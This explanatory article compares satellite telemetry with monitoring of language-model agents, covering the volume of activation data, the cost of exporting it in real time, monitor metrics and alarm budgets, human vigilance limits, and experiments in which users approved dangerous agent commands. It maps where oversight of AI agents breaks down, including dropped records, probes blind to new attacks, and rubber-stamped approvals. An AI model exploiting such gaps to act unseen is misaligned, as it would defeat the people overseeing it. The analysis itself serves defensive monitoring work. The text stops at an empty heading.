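# Monitoring high-volume telemetry from autonomous systems, and why their internal computation may not be inspectable in real time

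## What is telemetry, and what would it mean to inspect a system's computation?

Telemetry is data that a running system sends out about its own condition and activity, for others to watch or store. The word comes from the Greek for "far" and "measure". In 1874 French engineers built a system that sent weather and snow-depth readings from Mont Blanc to Paris. Seventy years later the V-2 rocket radioed four measurements to the ground, and a satellite today may have thousands of telemetry channels. Telemetry is most needed for autonomous systems, because they act for long stretches without a person approving each step.

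People who monitor telemetry usually want to know the system's internal state, meaning the values inside it that, together with its future inputs, determine what it does next. In a satellite, these values include its spin rate, its battery charge and the contents of its memory. Telemetry includes some of these values directly and shows only the effects of others.

In control theory, a system is formally "observable" if an observer can work out its internal state from its outputs. Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, for the logs, metrics and timings they build into a program to follow it from outside. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) uses the word in this looser sense, for everything from a model's internal numbers to the timing of the chips that run it. "Instrumentation" is a better name for this, since a program can log a great deal without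 the logs being enough to work out its internal state.

### A satellite and its channels

A satellite may have several hundred telemetry channels. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), who built the benchmark with the agency's operations engineers, define a channel as a list of samples, each with a time and a value. Some channels carry sensor readings such as temperature or electrical power, while others carry status flags or describe the work of the onboard computer. Each belongs to a subsystem, such as propulsion, thermal control or attitude control, which keeps the craft pointing the right way. Operators also send the satellite commands, called telecommands, whose effect on the channels ranges from none to a strong disturbance.

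Nobody can follow hundreds of channels by eye all day, so operators rely on monitors, which are software that scores telemetry and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest kind, the limit check, uses the measured value itself as the score and a threshold that engineers set in advance. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, explain that limit checks can miss a value that is within its limits but wrong for the moment when it occurs. A panel temperature that is normal in sunlight would be strange an hour into the Earth's shadow.

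A monitor can instead score telemetry by its prediction error, the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicted. If the model predicts 21.0 degrees and the sensor reads 24.5, the prediction error is 3.5 degrees, regardless of the fixed limits.

An anomaly is a departure from predicted or usual behaviour, and it may or may not be a fault. The European operators use the word more narrowly, for unplanned and unwanted changes, and classify planned but unusual changes separately. For example, a reset is an anomaly in their sense unless it follows a telecommand. Kotowski and colleagues note that software usually cannot tell these two classes apart the first time a kind of event occurs without extra expert knowledge. The wider sense is therefore more practical for describing monitors, because they measure the departure itself.

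### A language-model agent

The other example is an agent that writes code and calls tools. It is built around a language model, a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a given text. The model produces a paragraph by repeating this computation for each token.

Most current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) lay out their workings in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token of the input. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them only by adding to them. The running total is the residual stream: the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. There is one such list for every token position. In the fifth layer, for example,

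h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + f₅

where h₄ is the list as the fourth layer left it, a₅ is the contribution of the layer's attention block, and f₅ is the contribution of its feed-forward block. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same rule for every layer.

The attention block moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of information from those positions. Because it never uses later positions, only the last position can draw on the whole text. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by a matrix of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

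After the last layer, the program multiplies the list at the last position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. The program then adds the token to the text and starts another pass.

An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes on the way from input to output. Activations include the residual stream after each layer, the attention weights, and the values inside the feed-forward block. The learned matrices are not activations, since they stay the same from one pass to the next. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the residual stream alone accounts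 for 131,072 values at each token position.

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, turns some of that text into deeds. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
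2. The model's output contains either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a directory.
3. If the output requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, including its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results.

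### Actions, written reasoning and activations

The agent produces three kinds of records, which can show different things. Its actions are the commands the harness ran and the files that changed. Its chain of thought is the reasoning text the language model writes before it answers or acts. Its activations are the numbers the model computes in producing both.

The satellite fits the same scheme, except that a conventional satellite produces no written reasoning. Its actions are thruster firings and the resulting turns. Its computed numbers are the working values of the onboard software, such as the current estimate of where the craft is pointing, and the telemetry channels carry some of them.

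Sisodia puts chain of thought and tool calls in the same layer of her scheme because an outside monitor can read both without access to the model's internals. This grouping is sensible for an engineer deciding what to install, but too coarse for judging evidence. In *ReAct* (2022), an early method for making language models alternate between reasoning and acting, a written thought has no effect on the outside environment and so brings nothing back from it. Actions do affect the environment, so anyone can check a record of them against the world. For example, if the log shows that a command deleted a file, the file should be gone. Written reasoning can't be checked this way. It is an output of the model's forward passes, and it may not match the computation that led to the action.

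Access also differs. In the exchange Bolin prints, the user's machine receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that only the provider's server can decrypt. The person running the agent can therefore see all of its actions and a summary of its reasoning, but none of its activations.

### How to grade a monitor

A monitor can score any of these records. For a network's activations, it usually uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the residual stream by a learned weight and adds the results. A high total counts as a sign that the property is present.

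The same few quantities measure a monitor's performance, whatever it reads. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful, and a monitor scores every action. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All actions | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms raised on harmful cases, here 80 of 278, or about 29%.

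Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, a reviewer who works through these alarms will find nothing wrong in seven out of ten. High recall with low precision is a long-standing complaint in spaceflight. Hundman and colleagues report that on the Space Shuttle mission STS-115, two NASA tools detected every anomaly that the engineers had identified, but also flagged many harmless events.

The alarm budget is the highest false-alarm rate that the available reviewers have time to review. If they can review only 99 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless actions, the budget is 1%, and the monitor in the table exceeds it. Its operators can raise the threshold to meet the budget, but they will probably lose some of the 80 detections.

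Researchers often use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful actions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful action scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

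AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no reviewer could accept, and two monitors with equal AUROC can have very different detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kotowski and colleagues left such measures out of their benchmark because its metrics had to work on yes-or-no detections.

### Capture, transmission and interpretation

A monitor can only score the data it receives. To inspect a value inside a running system, someone has to capture the value, transmit it in time, and know what it means.

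Capture means copying a value before it disappears. On a satellite, engineers decide before launch which quantities get a sensor and which variables of the onboard software get a channel, and nothing else is recorded. In a language model, the hardware soon reuses the memory that held most activations, so they are lost unless the software has saved them. Saving them also requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not ordinarily have. A partial remedy is replay, which means running the model again on stored inputs to recompute activations that were not saved. This happens after the event, so it can help an investigation but cannot stop the original action.

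Telemetry is real-time if it arrives early enough to act on before the action concerned takes effect, so the deadline depends on the action. If a satellite will fire its thrusters tomorrow, a reading that arrives in an hour is real-time. If an agent has requested a command that deletes a directory, the time available runs from the request until the harness executes the command. A review half an hour after that is prompt but not real-time. Engineers also call software "real-time" if it processes data as fast as the data arrives, but such software can keep pace and still produce its result after the directory is gone. Every activation behind the command exists before the command runs, because the model has to compute the tokens of the request first. The difficulty is copying, moving and reading so many numbers before the harness executes the command.

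Even a value that arrives complete and early must still be interpreted. An engineer can look up what 24.5 degrees on a given satellite panel implies because the channel has a name and a unit, but a number in the residual stream has neither. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason. If someone rotated the residual stream, mixing its numbers into a new set, and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, each number would be different but the model would behave exactly as before. The design therefore gives no fixed meaning to, say, the 1,907th of the 4,096 numbers.

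The residual stream is also crowded, because all the layers pass information through it and a single feed-forward block typically computes four times as many values as the stream has numbers. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a single value inside the feed-forward block is more likely to mean something by itself than a number in the stream, because the non-linear function acts on each of the block's values separately.

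Inspecting a system's computation requires capturing, transmitting and interpreting a record of it. An operator deciding whether to stop a command cannot use a stored activation that nobody can interpret, or a legible log that arrives after the command has run. The remaining question is which of these tasks fails for each kind of record, and why.

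## How much internal data does a running system produce, and can it be exported in time?

For a language model, the volume of internal data follows from a few published dimensions. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient case. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives it 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, in a format called bfloat16 that takes two bytes per number. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, lists the same dimensions. One reading of the residual stream per layer therefore comes to

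40 layers × 5,120 numbers × 2 bytes = 409,600 bytes

or about 0.41 MB for each token, which is itself only a few bytes of text.

The data rate is proportional to the number of tokens the processor handles each second. A graphics processor (GPU) that serves many users works on their requests in batches. Suppose a busy one handles 10,000 tokens a second, counting both the prompts it reads and the text it generates. The residual stream alone would then produce 4.1 GB a second, or about 354 TB a day, from one GPU. At 1,000 tokens a second, it would produce about 35 TB a day.

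### Attention patterns grow with the context

The residual stream takes the same space for every token, but the attention weights do not. An attention block consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each compute their own weights. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-14B has 40 heads in each of its 40 layers and can handle a context of 128K tokens. Each token therefore has 1,600 sets of weights, and each set contains one weight for every token so far. At two bytes per weight, the token at position n produces

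1,600 × n × 2 bytes = 3,200n bytes

At position 128, a token's attention weights take up as much space as its residual-stream readings. They take up 32 MB at position 10,000 and about 420 MB at the end of a full context. Each token adds a longer row of weights than the one before it, so the total grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 10,000 tokens yields about 4.1 GB of residual-stream readings and about 160 GB of attention weights.

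A head computes its weights by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with another list for each earlier position, the key. Saving the queries and keys instead of the weights keeps the same information in less space. Qwen3-14B has 40 query heads but only 8 key heads per layer, and each list has 128 numbers, so saving all of them takes about 0.49 MB per token, however long the text is. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The add-on saves the queries and keys of selected heads so that an analyst can recompute the weights afterwards.

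### How this compares with other telemetry

Cloud operators already monitor the machines on which such models run. In *Seeing is believing*, Chen, Chien and colleagues (2026) collected about 700 metrics per host, including processor load, cache misses, network traffic and GPU power. Sampling every tenth of a second produced 23 to 37 KB a second. The researchers then grouped highly correlated metrics and kept one from each group, which left about 400 metrics at 14 to 22 KB a second. This telemetry can show that a machine is running slowly, and often why, but it doesn't record what the model is computing.

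Earth-observation satellites are at the other end of the scale. In 2018, Hundman and colleagues expected NISAR, a radar satellite of NASA and the Indian space agency, to generate around 85 TB a day, and NASA Earthdata still projected nearly that much after the launch. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gives about 80 TB a day and specifies that this figure counts data products, which include the results of processing on the ground. JPL's *Mission Overview* puts the planned downlink from the satellite itself much lower, at roughly 5 TB a day (about 35 terabits from one radar and 4 to 6 terabits from the other). Nearly all of this data describes the Earth's surface, not the condition of the satellite.

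| Data | Average rate | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Host-level telemetry, about 700 metrics | 23–37 KB/s | 2–3.2 GB |
| NISAR, planned downlink | 56–59 MB/s | about 5 TB |
| NISAR, projected data products | about 1 GB/s | 80–85 TB |
| Qwen3-14B, residual stream at 10,000 tokens/s | 4.1 GB/s | 354 TB |
| Qwen3-14B, attention weights at the same speed, with 1,000 tokens of context | 32 GB/s | 2,800 TB |

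One GPU's residual stream would thus be about 70 times NISAR's planned downlink and more than 100,000 times the telemetry of the GPU's host.

### From the processor to the host

The GPU soon overwrites activations because its memory is scarce. That memory also has to hold the model's learned weights, the current batch of requests, and the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the software keeps to avoid recomputing them. Keeping the activations would leave less room for requests. The extraction function built into the Hugging Face library holds internal values until a whole batch has finished. In tests reported in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), it ran out of memory at a batch size of 64.

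Engineers write most of these models in PyTorch, where they can use a forward hook to copy each activation to the host computer as soon as it exists. A forward hook is a Python function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes. Copying this way is slow partly because the computation waits while the data crosses to the host. The hook also interferes with CUDA graphs, an optimisation in which the software records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it without new instructions from the host for each operation. A Python function cannot run during the replay, so the software has to use a slower method.

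Yu and colleagues measured both slowdowns on Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model in the same family, with 64 requests at a time. They timed a step that processes the prompts (prefill) and a step that generates the next token of each answer. Forward hooks made prefill take 114% longer and generation 117% longer. Hugging Face's built-in extraction barely disturbs the computation but does wait for the copy, and it added 106% to prefill and 11% to generation. Waiting adds more to prefill because the GPU processes all 128 tokens of every prompt at once and so produces far more data per step.

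Researchers who save activations for later study accept the delay. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), saving the residual stream slowed generation substantially, and the local runs took several weeks to months. The stored files totaled about 3 TB, an amount the hypothetical GPU above would produce in 12 minutes.

Even if the computation does not have to wait, the data must still cross the connection between GPU and host, which is much slower than the GPU's own memory. For an Nvidia A100, *HeteroCache* (2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 1,935 GB a second and a theoretical 31.5 GB a second in each direction over its PCIe connection to the host. The connection also slows transfers from host to GPU. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) examines systems that keep the keys and values of earlier tokens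 in the host's memory and load them when needed, and finds that these transfers can take up 99% of the time for a request.

Exporting the residual stream at 4.1 GB a second would use about 13% of the A100's connection. Exporting the attention weights would use all of it once each token had about 1,000 others before it, a modest context length for an agent whose prompt includes the results of earlier tool calls.

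A buffer helps with short bursts, but not when the software keeps capturing data faster than the connection can carry it. Suppose the software captures 40 GB a second and the connection carries 30. The surplus fills a 2 GB buffer in a fifth of a second and a 20 GB buffer in two seconds. From then on, the software must either delay the computation or discard data.

### What DMI-Lib achieves

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib (short for Deep Model Inspector) to remove the avoidable part of this cost. It has three components.

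1. A hook point is a small module that an engineer inserts into the model's code wherever a value is of interest, which takes two lines of code. When the computation reaches it, the GPU copies the value to a reserved area of its own memory and continues. Because the copy is an ordinary GPU operation, it can be part of a CUDA graph.
2. The reserved area is a ring buffer, a block of memory that the software fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. A second, much smaller ring holds a short note on each copy, with its position and length. The host can check these notes without interrupting the GPU.
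3. An exporter on the host watches for new notes, transfers the data in batches while the GPU works on, and attaches the request and token positions to which each value belongs. It then passes the records to a database.

The main test ran 500 requests from real chatbot conversations on one Nvidia H100 GPU, using three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. With seven hook points per layer (280 in total on Qwen3-14B), DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time, 3.6% on average. PyTorch's forward hooks added 34% to 60% for the same values. NNsight, a research library for inspecting models, added 54% to 71%.

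The researchers also tested the system on a live server, where requests arrive at irregular intervals, and captured the residual stream after every layer. This raised the time per generated token by less than 10% at rates up to 16 requests a second. In the same test, an earlier version of vLLM Hook made the first token take 10 to 15 times as long to arrive, even at one request a second, because each hook stopped the computation to copy its data. Ko and colleagues redesigned version 1 to work with CUDA graphs, so that result does not apply to it. They describe its remaining overhead as small but give no figure, and they still advise users to hook as few values as possible.

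Yu and colleagues then deliberately overloaded their own system. They ran only prefill, which produces data fastest, and switched on all 325 hook points, including the attention weights. The overhead rose to 575% to 726%, so a 100-second job would take 11 to 14 minutes. Forward hooks were not much worse, with an overhead of 807%. Larger ring buffers only delayed the slowdown. With a small set of hook points, the overhead in the same test was 13% to 32%.

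To deal with overload, an operator using DMI-Lib can either enable fewer hook points before the run starts or let the software stop recording some requests during the run. In one test, not recording some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. The model still answered every request, but there are no activations to examine for the unrecorded ones.

Capturing selected data therefore adds little overhead during normal operation, though this isn't true of capturing everything. Better engineering nearly eliminates the delay from interrupting the GPU, but the connection can still carry only a fixed amount of data per second.

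The low overhead figures depend on the load. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter model, the system handled about 1,050 tokens a second, roughly a tenth of the rate assumed above. If each of seven hook points per layer copied as many numbers as the residual stream holds, Qwen3-14B would produce 2.9 MB per token. At 10,000 tokens a second, that is 29 GB a second, almost the full capacity of the A100's connection. A busier server would likely have higher overhead unless it used fewer hook points.

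Saving the data to disk also adds time. In the main comparison, the database was in the host's memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Writing to disk lengthened the separate 4-billion-parameter run by 4.9%.

Low overhead also does not guarantee that data arrives in real time. The tests measure how much capture slows the model, not how long a record takes to reach a monitor. The exporter starts a transfer only once enough data has accumulated or a time limit has expired. To check activations before an agent's command takes effect, an operator would have to make the harness hold the command until the monitor had received and scored the last batch. The wait may well be short on a lightly loaded server, but under overload the necessary records could be at the back of the queue, or the software could have dropped them.

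### Instrumentation can change the computation

Copying a value from a running model can slightly change the model's output. Compilers speed up a model by fusing several operations into one GPU program, where intermediate values can stay in a precise 32-bit format. A hook point placed between two of those operations forces the GPU to write the value to memory in the model's 16-bit format and read it back. This rounds 3.14159 to 3.140625, for example, and every later calculation uses the rounded number.

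Yu and colleagues tested whether hook points change the output of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. At most positions, including the residual stream and the feed-forward block, the output was bit-for-bit identical with and without a hook point. Hook points on the queries and keys changed the output when the model ran in bfloat16, but the difference disappeared with 32-bit numbers throughout. Such tiny rounding errors can change which token the program picks when two candidates have almost equal scores, and the rest of the text may then differ.

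This matters most when operators switch instrumentation on only for an investigation, because the program they test then differs slightly from the one that runs in service. If the hook points are always active, the record describes the computation that actually took place, including its rounding.

Some values never reach the GPU's main memory. In the simplest implementation of attention, the GPU writes the whole table of weights to main memory, then uses it to combine information from earlier positions. Fused attention, best known from FlashAttention, processes the earlier positions in blocks. It computes the weights for one block, adds that block's contribution to a running total, and discards the weights before starting the next block. This saves memory and time, but it never produces a complete table, so DMI-Lib cannot copy the weights without changes to the fused program.

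To record attention weights, Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the plain implementation. In one demonstration they captured every attention weight of Qwen3-0.6B for a 17-token prompt, and found a head in which a repeated name attends to its first occurrence. The model has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so this was only about 130,000 weights. For long texts, the plain implementation is slower and uses much more memory, so a provider has good reason not to use it in service. A provider could instead recompute the weights from saved queries and keys, but capturing those values changed the output of Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16.

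### Choosing what to keep

Spacecraft engineers have long worked with connections far slower than PCIe. On Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in 1998 to try out new technology, they tested an approach called beacon operations. Software on board assessed the craft's health and summarized the result as one of four radio tones, which ranged in urgency from no need for contact to an emergency. Each tone carried two bits of information, and operators needed to schedule a full telemetry session only when the tone indicated that one was needed.

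Such a summary reduces the amount of data to transmit but requires computation on board, which may also be limited. Deep Space 1 carried a neural network called ELMER, which adjusted the alarm limits of sensors to reduce false alarms. Hundman and colleagues report that it covered only 10 temperature sensors because the craft lacked the memory and computing power for more. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a probe that runs alongside the model on the GPU and sends out only a score, so the activations need not leave the GPU.

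The designers of such a summary have to decide in advance what will matter. The tone on Deep Space 1 could indicate that something was wrong, but not which component was failing. It also depended on the onboard software's assessment, so if the software had missed a fault, the spacecraft would have sent the tone for good health.

The same limitation applies to hook points. In one example from Ko and colleagues, the configuration file specifies saving only the last token's query from 41 attention heads in an IBM model. Earlier research had identified these heads as important for detecting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. If a new kind of attack worked through other heads, the saved data might show nothing unusual, and nobody could check the discarded values later.

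DMI-Lib's rules for choosing which requests to leave unrecorded carry a similar risk. Under one rule, the software stops recording the newest requests first so that it can finish the records that are nearly complete. Under another, it gives priority to requests that match a pattern the operator has written, so a harmful request that matches no pattern is among the first to go unrecorded. Both rules leave gaps in the record during busy periods.

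Even experts may choose the wrong signals to record. In their work on host-level telemetry, Chen and colleagues deliberately placed a communication process on the wrong side of a two-processor machine, far from the network card. The cause lay in the processor and its memory, but the recurring anomalies were in the GPU's memory clock, the GPU's power consumption and the disks' response time. An engineer who reasoned from the cause and recorded only processor and memory metrics would have missed them. Removing correlated metrics is also risky, because two metrics that move together in normal operation may diverge during a fault, and an engineer who kept only one of them would not see it.

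At 37 KB a second, operators can keep all 700 metrics. At several gigabytes a second, they can't keep everything for long and have to choose what to save. If a language model's inputs still exist, rerunning the model on them can recover some of the values that nobody saved. Satellite operators can't recover a missing physical measurement this way, because no later computation can measure last week's temperature at a place that had no sensor.

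## How much can people review, and how few false alarms does that allow?

A million tokens of English text is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, an ordinary speed for prose. The GPU in the earlier example processes 10,000 tokens a second, so it handles that much in 100 seconds, and keeping pace with it would take 1,800 people reading around the clock. Much of an agent's text is repetition, because each prompt includes the conversation so far, but reading even a tenth of the volume would take 180 people. These estimates cover only the text, not the model's activations.

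Logs are also harder to read than prose. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. They left out seven logs longer than 200,000 characters because, in their view, neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. At six characters per word, 200,000 characters is about 33,000 words, which takes a little over two hours to read.

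Reading only the end of a log is a poor substitute for reading all of it, because the reviewer will usually see the consequences of an error and not the error itself. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, so these percentages depend on its judgment.

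People can't read all the telemetry, so operators ask them to watch a display, respond to alarms or approve individual actions. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied this kind of work for decades.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, radar operators on long patrols missed signals that they would easily have seen at the start of a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory and reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour session.

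Mackworth's signals were frequent compared with serious misbehaviour by an autonomous system. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity itself in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Misses increased because people who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

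Both experiments used pictures, so their percentages don't apply to someone reading an agent's log. The effect probably runs in the same direction there, and reviewers of agents may face targets far rarer than one in a hundred.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator has to watch a process in which little happens, which Mackworth's volunteers did badly. The operator also loses practice at the task, and may have to take over just when it is unusually difficult. An automatic alarm can help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working.

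Bainbridge also argued that some checks are impossible in real time. If designers install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and faster, the operator can't follow each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The same applies to a reviewer who sees an agent's commands but can't follow the billions of operations behind them.

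### Too many alarms

Alarms free operators from watching a display only if there are few enough to deal with. The explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 became the standard example of alarm overload. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The regulator's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

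The regulator's case summary, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists other problems besides the alarms. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators' screens gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The operators would have had to compare the valve reading with other measurements to work out that it was wrong, while new alarms kept arriving.

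Engineers now have numerical guidance on how many alarms an operator should receive. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association publishes the best-known guide, EEMUA 191. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* notes that the Health and Safety Executive endorsed its third edition as balanced and proportionate advice. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the guide's two main benchmarks:

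- In steady operation, an operator should receive on average no more than one alarm every ten minutes.
- After a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should appear in the first ten minutes.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them, and gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to an account quoted by Human Factors 101, operators at an Esso plant normally dealt with three or four hundred alarms a day, and investigators once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift. The steady-state benchmark for a shift of that length is 72 alarms.

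These benchmarks assume that an operator can deal with an alarm quickly. Under HSE's principles, every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have enough time to carry it out. A high-temperature alarm can meet this standard if the procedure is to open a cooling valve. An alarm on an agent's trajectory often has no response more specific than "read the trajectory and decide". If that takes 15 minutes, one person can handle four alarms an hour, fewer than the six the industrial guidance allows.

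### Approving an agent's commands

Operators of coding agents have often relied on a simpler arrangement in which the user approves each action before it happens. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. This is real-time oversight in the strict sense, since nothing runs or changes until the user answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

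A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they do scrutinise some requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger either.

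The same article reports a more informative controlled experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Approving it was harmless because the software had changed only the displayed text.

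Testers also refused less often in longer sessions. About 17% refused the dangerous request when it came early, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests. Each session contained only one dangerous request, so these figures compare different people. Still, the pattern is consistent with people no longer reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

The alternative in this experiment was auto mode, in which a language model checks commands in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Anthropic makes the product that performed better. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer with more to lose might do better, but it would take a big difference in motivation to close a gap this large.

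Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different work.

Many users also stop approving commands one by one. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. An earlier Anthropic study found that automatic approval became more common as users gained experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere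 else* reported. By 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Some of this may be justified trust, but people still check fewer commands.

### From review hours to an alarm budget

The number of cases people can review carefully sets the alarm budget. Suppose a company runs 10 million trajectories, 10 of which are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which sounds strict. The reviewers then receive

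10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Reviewing the alarms at 15 minutes each takes about 2,500 hours. If the 10 million trajectories are one day's work, the company needs more than 300 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and a typical reviewer will go weeks without seeing a true alarm.

Ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 80 hours in total, enough to review 320 alarms at 15 minutes each. If the monitor checks 10 million harmless trajectories in that time, it can falsely flag at most about 0.003% of them, or roughly one in 31,000.

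An operator might also want a certain share of the alarms to be true. Let p be the share of trajectories that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = Dp / (Dp + F(1 − p))

Half the alarms are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens when F = Dp / (1 − p). With the numbers above, F is about 0.00009%, so the monitor can raise at most one false alarm per 1.1 million harmless trajectories. The table shows the range between these cases, assuming detection stays at 90%.

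| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Review time | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9 | 25,000 hours | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 2,500 hours | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 252 hours | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9 | 27 hours | 8% |
| 0.00009% | 9 | 9 | 4.5 hours | 50% |

In practice, detection would probably fall as the threshold rose. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful trajectory they open. If they were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would recognise one of the nine.

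These results depend heavily on how common harm is. If 10,000 of the 10 million trajectories were harmful, the monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 9,000 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so almost half of the alarms would be real. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for catching common mistakes can therefore make a monitor useless for catching rare sabotage. Operators rarely know in advance how common the rarest harms are, so they can't be sure whether a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough for it to be useful.

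### Repeated checks

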